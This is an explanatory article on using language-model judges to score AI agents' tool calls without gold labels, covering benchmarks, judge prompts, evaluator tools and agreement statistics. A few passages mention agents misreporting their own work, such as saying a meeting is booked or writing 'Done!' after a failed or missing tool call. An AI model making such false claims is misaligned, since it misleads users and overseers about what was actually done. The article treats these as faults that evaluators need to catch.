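# Judging tool calls without gold labels: how far language-model judges agree with people and with each other

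## Tool calls, gold labels and language models as judges

A tool call is a structured request by a language model to run an outside function, such as looking up a customer record, sending a message or booking a room. AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks for a user, act mainly through tool calls, so developers need to know how often the calls are right. A short program can check a call if somebody has written down the correct one in advance. Most deployed systems have no such record, so developers often ask a second language model, known as a judge, whether the call is right. Researchers have used judges in this way since 2023, but did not start testing systematically how well the judges do the job until 2026.

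### What a tool call looks like

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for tool calls. The model's prompt lists the available tools, and the model writes a call as code. The surrounding software intercepts and runs the code, then returns the result to the model, which replies to the user.

Take an invented office assistant. A user writes, "Book half an hour with Dana Reyes on 14 May at 3 pm." The assistant has two tools, `create_meeting` and `send_email`. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description that gives its name, its purpose, and the names and types of its arguments. The schema for `create_meeting` has three required arguments: `attendee` (text), `start` (a date and time) and `duration_minutes` (a whole number). The correct call is:

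`create_meeting(attendee="Dana Reyes", start="2026-05-14T15:00", duration_minutes=30)`

The assistant can go wrong in several ways.

| Fault | What the assistant does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | `send_email(to="Dana Reyes", body="Can we meet on 14 May at 3 pm?")` | The calendar stays empty |
| Missing argument | `create_meeting(attendee="Dana Reyes", start="2026-05-14T15:00")` | The meeting has no length |
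| Wrong argument value | `create_meeting(attendee="Dana Reyes", start="2026-05-14T03:00", duration_minutes=30)` | The meeting is at 3 am |
| Needless call | Books the meeting when the user only asked what "tentative" means on an invitation | Dana receives an invitation that nobody wanted |

Only the missing argument breaks the schema, so it is the only fault here that ordinary software would catch by itself. The other calls run without an error message.

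Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, used nearly the same four categories to study voice agents at the communications company Dialpad. They collected cases where a model made the right call from a typed request but the wrong one from a spoken version of it. Wrong argument values were the most common failure for all three models they examined, at 57.2% of failures for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, 54.3% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 39.5% for Qwen3-Omni.

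Many tasks need more than one call. The assistant might search a directory for Dana, check both calendars, book the slot and confirm the booking to the user. The trajectory is the full record of messages, calls and tool results, in order. An evaluator can score one call within it or the trajectory as a whole.

### Scoring against a gold label

A gold label is the call, or sequence of calls, that somebody has recorded in advance as correct for a request. A programmatic scorer (fixed code that applies rules) can compare a model's calls with the gold label.

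The best-known scorer of this kind comes from a public benchmark, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). It turns each call into an abstract syntax tree, which keeps the code's structure and drops spacing and punctuation. According to *APIGen* (2024), the scorer checks the function name, the required parameters and the data types. It also compares the call with a reference call. When a request needs several calls, one bad call fails the whole item, according to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025). Some BFCL tests also run the call and inspect its output. Tree comparison always gives the same call the same score, and *Notation Matters* (2026) prefers it to a language-model judge because of cost and variance.

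Strict comparison works well for numbers and dates but poorly for free text. If the meeting tool had a title field, "Call with Dana" and "Dana Reyes call" would serve equally well, but an exact match would reject one of them. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a softer score. Its dataset has 109 conversations written by people, covering 86 tools. Function names and non-text values must match the gold label exactly, while text values receive partial credit from AlignScore, a trained model that measures how well two texts agree in content. So even a scorer built on gold labels may include a trained model.

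For a chain of calls, Alkhouli and colleagues multiply the scores of the individual calls:

$$S = \prod_{j=1}^{J} s_j$$

Three calls that each score 0.8 give a chain score of about 0.51. Each call is scored with the correct earlier calls and results already in the conversation, which isolates the step under test. The model therefore never has to recover from its own mistakes, and Alkhouli and colleagues acknowledge that the correct history can raise scores on later turns.

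Neither method does much to measure whether the model should have made a call at all. Ross and colleagues built the When2Call dataset to test that decision. Each question has four possible responses: make a tool call, ask a follow-up question, say that the request is beyond the available tools, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong, because they kept only questions that need a tool. For cases where asking is correct, they had a model rewrite a request to leave out one required piece of information. In the office example, that would be "Book half an hour with Dana Reyes on 14 May", with no time of day. For cases where declining is correct, they had the model write a closely related request that the tool could not fulfil.

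A model that recognises when a tool call is needed may still fail to recognise when one is not. When Laskar and colleagues ran a 300-question subset of When2Call as speech, Qwen3-Omni recognised 92.7% of the cases that needed a call but only 43.9% of those that did not.

Another approach checks the result of the calls instead of their wording. The benchmark τ²-Bench places an agent in a simulated service setting with a database, and its scorer checks the database at the end, along with some required actions and statements. For the office assistant, such a check would look for exactly one half-hour meeting with Dana at 3 pm on 14 May, whether or not the assistant had consulted her calendar first.

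State checks can give the wrong verdict when the expected state is wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read complete trajectories and compared their verdicts with the official ones. The experts judged the official verdict wrong in 40 of 200 tasks from BFCL's fourth version and 11 of 112 from τ²-Bench. In one τ²-Bench task, the user cancelled two flight reservations and wanted the total cost of the others. The agent correctly gave $708 but failed because the scorer required the text "1628", a total that still included the cancelled trips. In another, the user wanted to return two orders, but the agent only transferred the conversation to a human. The agent passed because the expected state was also an unchanged database.

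The exact error rates deserve some caution, because Vaghasiya and colleagues ran a single agent on each benchmark they audited and offer their own benchmark as a remedy. But the individual cases are easy to verify by hand, and they show that gold labels are made by people and can be wrong.

### Why deployed systems rarely have gold labels

A company that deploys an agent has its own tools, customers and rules about what counts as a correct action, and no public dataset covers these. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the business-software company ServiceNow, uses synthetic data instead of real business records, partly because real records involve private schemas, require a live or replayable environment for scoring, and seldom come with an independent way to certify that a recorded trajectory was right.

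Expert time is the next obstacle. Professional linguists wrote CONFETTI's conversations. They first had to invent a realistic scenario for a given set of tools, pass a review, and then act out both sides of the exchange. Even judging finished work is slow. The experts in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues needed 89 hours to review 496 tasks, or about 10.8 minutes each. At that rate, reviewing every task from a service that handles 10,000 a day would take 1,800 hours daily.

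Labels also go out of date as tools change. ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark, drew on more than 16,000 public web services. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried these services the following year in *StableToolBench*, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded.

More money would not fully solve the problem, because many requests have more than one good answer. In *ToolLLM*, the paper behind ToolBench, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) considered it infeasible to fix one correct path per request because the possible paths are endless and the services change. They were surprised that human experts often disagreed about which of two paths was better. Some preferred a quick answer from a few calls, while others preferred an agent that cross-checked its information.

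Laskar and colleagues give two examples from CONFETTI. In the first, a user asks for a hotel in Portland, and the model asks for dates and preferences. The gold label is an immediate search, so the reply counts as wrong, although many travel agents would have done the same. In the second, a user asks about the capital of Jamaica. The model correctly answers Kingston, but the gold label is a lookup in a knowledge base. This label may be justified, because a company can have good reasons to want every factual answer to come from its own documents, and the user's question would not reveal that policy.

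### Judging with and without the label

A judge is a language model that scores the output of another model, called the generator. In reference-free judging, the judge's prompt contains the user's request, the tool schemas, the generator's output and sometimes the results the tools returned. In reference-aware judging, the prompt also contains the gold label.

With the gold label for the Dana meeting in its prompt, a judge mostly has to compare two lines of code and decide whether any difference matters. Without it, the judge has to work out from the request that 3 pm means 15:00, that half an hour means 30, and that `create_meeting` suits the purpose better than `send_email`. Verma and colleagues call this "a fundamentally harder inference problem". The judge also can't learn some facts from the request or the schema, such as whether the company employs two people named Dana Reyes.

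Deployed systems still need reference-free judging, since a developer who had gold labels could often use a programmatic scorer. Reference-aware judging is useful where labels exist but scoring rules are too rigid, and researchers use it to measure how much difference the label makes.

The CONFETTI paper gives an early reason for caution about reference-free prompts. Alkhouli and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the conversation, the calls and the schemas, and asked it to flag invented argument values. As a baseline, they ran the same check on the gold calls their linguists had written, and GPT-4o-mini accepted only 83.1% of the values. Some of the rejected values may have been real annotation errors. But the prompt instructed the judge to treat any value not explicitly mentioned in the conversation as invented, with an airport code as an example, so even a human annotator's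 sensible inference would count as a fault.

### From chat to tool calls

The use of language models as judges began with chat. According to Verma and colleagues, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues established it in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations on which GPT-4's verdicts agreed strongly with human preferences. Zheng and colleagues also found biases, including a preference for answers in a certain position and for the judge's own output.

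Qin and colleagues applied the idea to tools in the same year. Their evaluator, ToolEval, used ChatGPT to decide whether a trajectory had fulfilled the request (the pass rate) and to choose the better of two trajectories (the win rate). For each decision, they collected at least four ChatGPT verdicts and took the majority. ToolEval agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of pass decisions and 80.3% of preferences.

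*AnyTool* (2024) compared judges with people on one part of ToolBench, using solutions from a different agent. GPT-3.5, the model family behind ToolEval, agreed with people 73.9% of the time, below the earlier 87.1%, while GPT-4 agreed 96.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues found a cause of error in ToolEval's procedure, which first had the judge decide whether a task was solvable. In the version they tested, an unsolvable task counted as a pass by default. They ran two agent methods three times each on the same 200 tasks. The judge marked 151 to 168 tasks as solvable when scoring the first method, but only 116 to 132 when scoring the second. It marked similar numbers of answers as solved, 16 to 20 and 17 to 22, but the pass rates were 31.5–37.5% for the first method and 46.5–55.0% for the second. Most of this gap came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts on whether the same tasks were solvable.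 Guo and colleagues then fixed the list of solvable tasks in advance and switched the judge to GPT-4.

Later papers tended to validate their judges with one quick comparison:

- *Learning to Ask* (2024) reports 90% accuracy on 50 cases for an automatic evaluator that included GPT-4o.
- *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) reports 88.3% on 77 cases for a judge trained on the verdicts of larger models.
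- *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) reports 83.2% agreement on 95 cases for GPT-4o.

Verma and colleagues criticise this whole line of work, including ToolEval, for relying on a single aggregate figure from a small sample. The criticism of sample size is a little unfair to ToolEval, whose human comparison drew on 300 instructions for each method, but the criticism of aggregation applies to all of the work. From a figure of 87%, a developer cannot tell whether the errors fall on hard requests or easy ones, or whether the judge passes bad calls or fails good ones. *ToolTurns* (November 2026) still supports its judge of task success with a single figure, a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.68.

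The systematic tests of 2026 instead tested judges both with and without the gold label. In May, Laskar and colleagues scored the same CONFETTI outputs both ways with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared these proprietary judges with open-weight Qwen3 models, which a company can run on its own machines when its data is private. In August, Verma and colleagues published 3,808 records with known correct call sequences at three levels of difficulty. They had six judges score the outputs of five generators both ways on tool choice, argument structure, order of calls and coverage of the request, for a total of 321,648 evaluations. Newer models have since overtaken the judges in both studies, so the results apply to those particular models.

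## What a judge is shown, what it is asked and how it scores

For each item to be judged, a program fills a prompt template with the user's request, the tool schemas and the generator's output. The template's fixed text specifies what the judge should check, which scores it may give and how to format its reply. For the meeting with Dana Reyes, the judge's whole reply might be "1", meaning correct. The program then extracts the score from each reply and averages the scores.

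In the main experiment by Verma and colleagues, about 3.3% of judge calls produced no usable score, even after two retries. The failures clustered on the longest generator outputs, where the judge's reply broke off or was malformed. Verma and colleagues dropped these items. Anyone who does the same with a deployed agent's output should check how many long items are lost, since those may also be the hardest.

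### Three prompts

Laskar and colleagues at Dialpad used a short prompt that gives the judge the conversation, the list of tools and the agent's response, and tells it to reply with only 1 or 0. The agent gets a 1 for identifying the right tool, or for making no call when no tool is relevant. The prompt does not mention argument values, although wrong values were the most common speech-related fault in the same study. A judge might still give a 0 for a wrong value, because the prompt also asks in general terms whether the response is "accurate to address the customer's concern". A developer who sees only the digit can't tell whether a wrong value was the reason for a 0.

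The second way to earn a 1 fits the data badly. Laskar and colleagues kept only the 313 CONFETTI items that require a tool call, so a response without one is always wrong by the gold label. Yet when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged without the gold label, both passed the direct answer about Jamaica's capital. The prompt also has no rule for clarifying questions. When the response in the Portland hotel case asked about dates, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it a 1 and GPT-5 gave it a 0.

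Verma and colleagues wrote a much longer prompt for AgentJudgeBench. The generator has 8 to 19 tools to choose from and must plan all its calls before any of them runs. The judge sees the request, the schemas and the plan, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of tool selection, parameter structure, order and coverage of the request, with a one-sentence justification for each score. The judge must start from 1.0 and go lower only for "a clear structural violation". On hard requests without the gold label, changing the default to 0.5 raised agreement with the programmatic scorer by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the generator.

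The prompt also forbids the judge to evaluate argument values. This makes sense when a call depends on results that do not exist yet. In one record, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 looks unusual, and the generator plans three calls. The third combines the results of the first two, so the generator fills in placeholders. A judge that required real values would have to reject the plan. But the ban also covers values that the user stated, such as the $184.73.

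The reference-aware version of this prompt instructs the judge to check that all required argument names are present. The reference-free version instructs it to check only whether the names in the call exist in the schema and belong to the tool. A judge could work out from the schema that a required argument is missing, but the reference-free prompt doesn't instruct it to do so.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, a study from Apple, used a judge for whole conversations. A simulated user sends pictures and requests, and an agent carries them out in 16 simulated application domains, such as email and shopping. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answers five pass/fail questions:

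- **Task completion:** Did the agent perform the main action, and did the tool call succeed?
- **Instruction following:** Is every required detail right, including names, dates and amounts?
- **Tool use validity:** Did the agent use tools in a valid and sufficient way? Any workable route counts.
- **No side effects:** Did the agent avoid unintended actions, such as extra database entries?
- **Information accuracy:** Is the final answer or result factually correct? Numbers may differ by up to 1% because of rounding.

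The agent succeeds only if all five answers are "pass". For each question, the judge writes a short analysis, gives its verdict and then cites its evidence. It may rely on tool results, database changes and images, but not on the agent's own statements, such as "Done!" after a failed call.

This design is only partly reference-free. The judge receives completion criteria written in advance for each task and a record of what changed in the database, but not a correct sequence of calls. For the meeting, the criteria might read, "The calendar contains one 30-minute meeting with Dana Reyes on 14 May at 3 pm." Writing such criteria for every request would take a company much of the effort needed to write gold labels.

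### The meeting under each prompt

The table shows how a judge that followed each prompt exactly would treat the four faults from the meeting example. The middle column uses the reference-free version of the AgentJudgeBench prompt.

| Fault | Laskar and colleagues | Verma and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails Dana instead of booking | Fail | May score full marks, because an email could plausibly help | Fail: the calendar has no meeting |
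| Leaves out the length | Pass | Full marks | Fail, unless the assistant reads the error and tries again |
| Books 3 am instead of 3 pm | Pass | Full marks | Fail: the time is wrong |
| Books a meeting when the user only asked what "tentative" means | Fail | Loses marks for tool selection and coverage, but can keep them for parameters and order | Fail: nobody asked for the booking |

The 3 am meeting is the most worrying row, because the call runs without an error message and passes under two of the three prompts. This was not a problem for Verma and colleagues, because the programmatic scorer they compared their judges with also checks only argument names. But a company that used the published prompt to monitor its own assistant would only check whether calls were structured correctly, and would not find out whether meetings were booked for the right time.

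The third design would catch all four faults, but it depends on the completion criteria. If whoever wrote them forgot to mention the meeting's length, the judge would have no reason to fail a two-hour meeting on the question about instruction following.

### Evaluators in common tools

Many developers will start from a ready-made evaluator instead of writing a prompt. One example is the *ToolCallCorrectness Judge* in MLflow, a widely used platform for tracking machine-learning systems. By default, it asks a language model whether the tool calls and their arguments are reasonable, given the request and the available tools, and returns "yes" or "no" with an explanation. A developer who has expected calls can supply them and choose whether a language model compares the calls by meaning or the names and arguments must match exactly. Both comparisons ignore the order of calls unless the developer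 changes a setting.

The MLflow evaluator requires at least one tool call in the record of a run, so it does not cover an assistant that tells the user "Your meeting is booked" without calling any tool. A developer needs another check for that case.

Arize, the company behind the evaluation tool Phoenix, splits the judgement between two evaluators and recommends running both. The tool selection evaluator, much like the Dialpad prompt, checks whether the model chose the right tool or was right to choose none. The tool invocation evaluator checks whether all required arguments are present and whether their values match what the user said. Each returns "correct" or "incorrect" with an explanation. In principle, the two together cover all four faults in the meeting example.

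In practice, the selection evaluator can also judge arguments, which were supposed to be the other evaluator's job. In Arize's sample of a failed verdict from the selection evaluator, the model chose the right flight search, but the judge marked it down for using dates in 2023. A prompt that leaves out argument values therefore does not guarantee that the judge will ignore them.

Arize's demonstration also shows how a judge can miss an error because it lacks a fact. A travel assistant with six tools received 30 requests, and in at least one flight search it used 2023 dates when the year was 2025. The invocation evaluator missed the error, but a third evaluator, which compared the calls with labelled ones, caught it. Arize then told both the assistant and the invocation evaluator that the year was 2025. The invocation evaluator's scores fell slightly, which Arize attributes to the stricter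 check. Because the assistant had changed too, the two sets of scores are hard to compare. Rescoring the old outputs with the evaluator's new prompt first would have been safer.

In the first run of this demonstration, the selection evaluator passed every item, while only 36% of calls matched the labels. Some of that gap came from the labels. When one user asked for hotels near Charles de Gaulle Airport, the assistant searched for "CDG Airport", but the label said "Paris". Arize considers the assistant's version arguably better.

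Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also has separate evaluators for tools and arguments, but it scores each call separately. For tool selection, the judge decides whether a call was justified at that point in the conversation. According to an older version of the Strands documentation, a "no" can mean that the call was unjustified, inappropriate or premature. For arguments, the judge checks whether it can trace each value to earlier messages or tool results, as described in Strands Agents' *Tool Parameter Accuracy Evaluator*.

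Tracing values should catch the 3 am booking, since the user said 3 pm. It is less suited to catching a missing argument, which has no value to trace. It can also be too strict. If the user never gave a length, a judge that does not know the company's default is 30 minutes may treat the 30 in the call as invented.

### One call or the whole trajectory

The Strands Agents parameter evaluator returns one verdict for each tool call, so a developer can see which call went wrong. MLflow's evaluator gives one verdict for the whole record, with the details in its explanation. The judge in Ma and colleagues' study also gives one overall result, but its five answers show what kind of fault it found.

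Some faults appear only in the sequence of calls. Suppose the office assistant looks up Dana in the directory, checks both calendars and then stops. Each call was justified and had correct arguments, so a call-by-call evaluator would return only "yes", even though the meeting was never booked. Conversely, the assistant might leave out the meeting's length, read the error message and then book the meeting correctly. The first attempt should fail a call-by-call evaluation, but the full trajectory can reasonably pass. Strands offers a separate evaluator for the sequence of calls, and a developer who cares about both kinds of fault will need both scores.

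Combining many verdicts into one makes small errors add up. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of good calls, and its mistakes are independent of one another. If a trajectory passes only when every call passes, a perfect trajectory of ten calls will pass with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A judge asked five questions with the same error rate would pass about 77% of perfect trajectories. Real mistakes are probably not independent, so these figures are only a guide. But requiring every answer to be "pass" makes a judge stricter, which is useful if passing a bad trajectory is worse than failing a good one.

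The rule can also change which agent scores higher. Ma and colleagues also calculated a score in code that gives partial credit for how closely the final database matches the expected one. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Claude 4.5 Opus on this measure, 0.865 to 0.848. Under the judge's all-or-nothing rule, Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in 48.8% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 41.5%. About half of the runs with a database score of at least 0.8 failed under the judge's rule. Many of these had performed the main action but got a detail wrong or did something extra.

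### Temperature, reasoning and prompt format

Verma and colleagues tested whether changes to a judge's settings or prompt improve its scores. They measured alignment with their programmatic scorer, which gives each of the four properties a value from 0 to 1. If $p_m$ is the scorer's value for property $m$ and $\ell_m$ is the judge's, alignment on one item is:

$$1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} |p_m - \ell_m|$$

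For the $184.73 purchase, the generator made the right three calls but swapped the first two. The scorer compares calls position by position, so it gave one third for order and 1 on the other three measures. A judge, the open-weight model QwQ-32B, gave 1 on all four, which puts alignment at 83.3%. The judge's order score was reasonable, since the first two calls do not depend on each other. Alignment measures agreement with the scorer's strict rule, so a reasonable score can lower it.

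Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Verma and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B as a judge at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and its average alignment varied by at most 0.6 points at any level of difficulty, with or without the gold label. The average for a second judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which was tested only with the gold label, varied by at most 0.25 points.

These are averages over thousands of items, so they do not show how often individual verdicts change. If one call flips from pass to fail and another flips from fail to pass, the average stays the same. Ma and colleagues ran their judge three times on the same trajectories from two agents, and the success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Such small variation is reassuring for comparing agents, but it too is little guide to how stable single verdicts are. Strands Agents warns that the same case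 can produce different results and recommends running it several times, which seems wise when a verdict decides whether a particular call goes ahead.

Step-by-step reasoning made even less difference. Verma and colleagues ran QwQ-32B with its reasoning switched on and off, across four generators, three levels of difficulty and both gold-label conditions. Alignment changed by 0.3 points or less in each of the 24 comparisons. Reasoning could still help a judge in other settings. The test used one judge model, and the prompt told it to ignore values and default to 1.0, which left it little to reason about. The experiment did not test judgments that depend on values, such as whether "this weekend" matches the dates in a hotel search.

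Prompt format had the largest effect of the three. Verma and colleagues compared their structured prompt with a short free-form one that asks the judge to assess the same four properties without defining them. When Qwen3-32B judged output from Llama-3.3-70B, the structured prompt raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When QwQ-32B judged output from the much smaller SmolLM3-3B, the structured prompt raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but the free-form prompt was 0.8 points better on hard requests.

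The judge saw the gold label in all of these format tests, so they do not establish how much a structured prompt helps a reference-free judge. The two prompts also differ in more than structure, because the free-form version drops the ban on judging values and the default of 1.0, and allows any score between 0 and 1. A judge using it might mark a call down for a wrong value, which would lower its alignment with the scorer because the scorer ignores values. Part of the gain from the structured prompt may therefore come from telling the judge the scorer's rules.

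If a company has a definite rule about what counts as correct, the developer should include it in the prompt, as Arize did with the year. It is best to test whether this improves the verdicts on the company's own examples, because the effect in Verma and colleagues' study varied with the judge, the generator and the difficulty.

### Turning three levels into pass or fail

A scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 lets a judge mark a call as partly right, but many developers want a pass or fail. Verma and colleagues tested the effect of converting the three-point scale to pass or fail. They changed a judge's 0.5 to 0 if the programmatic scorer's value was below 0.5, and to 1 otherwise. The table shows average alignment before and after this conversion, with the gold label in the judge's prompt.

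| Judge | Three levels | Pass or fail | Share of 0.5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 87.6% | 94.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 95.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 94.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.8% | 96.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 90.0% | 12.2% |

GPT-OSS-20B rises from fifth place to first, replacing QwQ-32B. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

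The reshuffle happens because the conversion rule changes each 0.5 to match the scorer's value, so every 0.5 counts as right. A judge that gave 0.5 to everything would get a perfect score. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B used 0.5 most often, so they gained the most, 11.9 and 13.0 points respectively.

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule inflates these scores and recommend keeping the three levels. But they also advise developers who need pass or fail to prefer GPT-OSS-20B over QwQ-32B, and the test does not support this advice. A deployed system has no scorer to settle the 0.5s, so the developer has to count them all as passes or all as fails. For GPT-5.4, that choice alone would move the pass rate by about 28 points, averaged over the four properties.

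## How agreement is measured and how to correct a judge's pass rate

When every verdict is a pass or a fail, four counts are enough to compare a judge with a person. In the test conversations of Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.4 plays the user, and a judge checks whether this simulated user behaved plausibly. One annotator labelled 100 of the conversations by hand, with these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
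|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Human fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Raw agreement, the simplest measure, is how often the two raters give the same verdict. Here it is 73 + 4 out of 100, or 77%. A judge that passed every conversation without reading it would have scored higher, at 90%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each of them passes an item:

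$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. The annotator passed 90% of the conversations and the judge passed 79%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.90 × 0.79 of the items and both would fail 0.10 × 0.21 of them:

$$P_e = 0.711 + 0.021 = 0.732 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.77 - 0.732}{1 - 0.732} = 0.142$$

So the judge did only slightly better than chance. The judge that passes everything unread would get a kappa of 0 despite its 90% agreement.

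*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scale from 1977 that calls a kappa up to 0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. These bands are conventions, and a judge with a "substantial" kappa can still have an error rate that a particular company would find unacceptable.

Raw agreement is hard to interpret without pass rates, because the same agreement can correspond to kappa values in very different bands. Suppose two judges agree on 80% of items, the figure that Laskar and colleagues report for Qwen3 and proprietary judges, and both pass the same share of items, $r$. Chance agreement is then $r^2 + (1-r)^2$. If both judges pass 50% of items, kappa is 0.60. At a pass rate of 76% it is about 0.45, and at 85% it is about 0.22. At 90% it is −0.11, because two judges that each fail 10% of items can disagree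 on 20% only if they never fail the same item.

A related weakness of kappa is that it depends on the data as well as the judge. A judge that correctly labels 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad outputs has a kappa of 0.80 against the truth if half of the outputs are good, but only 0.59 if 90% are good. Kappas from datasets with very different pass rates are therefore not directly comparable.

### False positives and false negatives

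Kappa also doesn't show in which direction a judge errs, but two other measures do. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that the judge passes, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good outputs that it fails. The judge of simulated users passed 6 of the 10 bad conversations, an FPR of 60%, and failed 17 of the 90 good ones, an FNR of 19%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of failures, which does lower kappa but does not explain why the judge missed 6 of the 10 failures. With only ten failures, the true FPR could plausibly lie anywhere from 31% to 83%. As a further check, Ma and colleagues removed the conversations in which the simulated user failed and report that the ranking of agents did not change. But the same judge decided which conversations to remove, so most of the failed ones may have stayed in.

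Youden's J combines the two error rates into one number:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often has a J of 0, and the judge of simulated users has a J of 0.21. Unlike kappa, J does not change with the share of good outputs, as long as the two error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that Collot and colleagues recommend J for choosing between judges for this reason. But J gives both error rates the same weight. If an agent can issue refunds, passing a bad call probably does more harm than failing a good one, so the developer should look at the two rates separately.

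### Paired verdicts and rankings

McNemar's test checks whether one rater is stricter than another on the same items. It ignores all the items on which they agree. If $b$ is the number of items that only the first rater passes and $c$ the number that only the second passes, the test statistic is:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

For the simulated users, $b$ is 17 and $c$ is 6, which gives a test statistic of about 5.3, above the usual 5% cutoff of 3.84. With so few items, computing the probability exactly is safer. If neither rater were stricter, each of the 23 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 6 would happen about 3.5% of the time. So the judge is probably stricter overall than the annotator, even though it missed most of the failures.

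A low value of the statistic does not show that two raters agree. If each passes 20 items that the other fails, the statistic is 0 even though they disagree on 40 items.

The test can also compare two judges against the same human labels. $b$ and $c$ then count the items that only the first judge gets right and those that only the second gets right. Ma and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts on the agent's work with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 trajectories. Claude 4.5 Sonnet matched the majority on 86 and the open-weight model Qwen 3.5-397B on 87. $b$ and $c$ therefore differ by one, so the test cannot show that either judge is more accurate.

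Some developers care less about single verdicts than about which agent is best. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two judges put the agents in the same order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of agent $i$, and there are $n$ agents without ties, it is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Ma and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen 3.5-397B each score ten agents. The squared differences between the two judges' rankings add up to 8 (tied agents share an average rank), which gives a rank correlation of about 0.95. Yet Qwen gave every agent a success rate 3 to 12 percentage points higher than Claude did. Rank correlation ignores such differences in level, so a developer can't use it to judge whether an agent succeeds often enough to deploy.

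The correlation also depends on how far apart the agents' success rates are. Under Claude, they ranged from 11.6% to 48.8%, and almost any competent judge would rank most of those agents correctly. So a correlation of 0.95 is weak evidence that a judge could distinguish two versions of the same agent whose success rates differ by two points.

### When careful people disagree

All the measures so far treat the human label as the truth, but for some items more than one verdict is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. The Portland hotel request, where the agent asked for dates before searching, is a likely example.

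Researchers usually have several people rate each output "pass" or "fail" and then take the majority, which can lead them to select the wrong judge. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 outputs are clearly good, 20 are clearly bad and 20 could reasonably go either way. When the human raters have to choose, most of them pass the 20 unclear outputs.

- Judge A also passes the 20 unclear outputs, but it wrongly passes 8 of the clearly bad ones.
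- Judge B fails the 20 unclear outputs and gets every clear one right.

The developer picks Judge A because it agrees with the majority label on 92% of outputs, compared with 80% for Judge B. But Judge A passed 40% of the clearly bad outputs, while all of Judge B's verdicts were reasonable.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), traces differences between human ratings to three sources. People may understand the task differently, make careless mistakes, or have to pick one answer when they find two reasonable. A majority vote helps with careless mistakes but not with forced choices, because people may share a tendency to pass unclear items while the judge does not.

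Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set, so the developer can see what share of raters accepted each answer. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. The earlier version of the paper tested the idea on whether online comments were toxic, which is far more open to interpretation than most tool calls. Some tool-call errors are clear, such as booking a meeting for 3 am when the user said 3 pm. Forced choice is more likely to cause problems when raters judge whether the model should have asked a question first or whether an extra lookup was needless.

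A simpler way for a developer to follow this advice is to add a third option, "either verdict is reasonable", to the form that human raters fill in, and then calculate agreement with and without the items that received it. If raters choose this option for many items, the company probably needs a clearer rule about what its agent should do.

### Comparing a judge with the differences between people

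A judge can't reasonably be expected to agree perfectly with people when people disagree with each other. Han and colleagues, a team at Nvidia, instead tested whether a judge differs from people more than people differ from each other. They had 54 models score 1,994 answers to questions, and three people scored the same answers. The models and the people were all judging text and could see a correct answer, so the results are little evidence of how well these models judge tool calls, though the method could work for tool calls too.

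Han and colleagues first calculated the correlation between each judge's scores and the average human score, and kept the 36 of 54 judges with a correlation of at least 0.80. Correlation only shows whether scores rise and fall together, so a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low would still correlate almost perfectly with the human scores.

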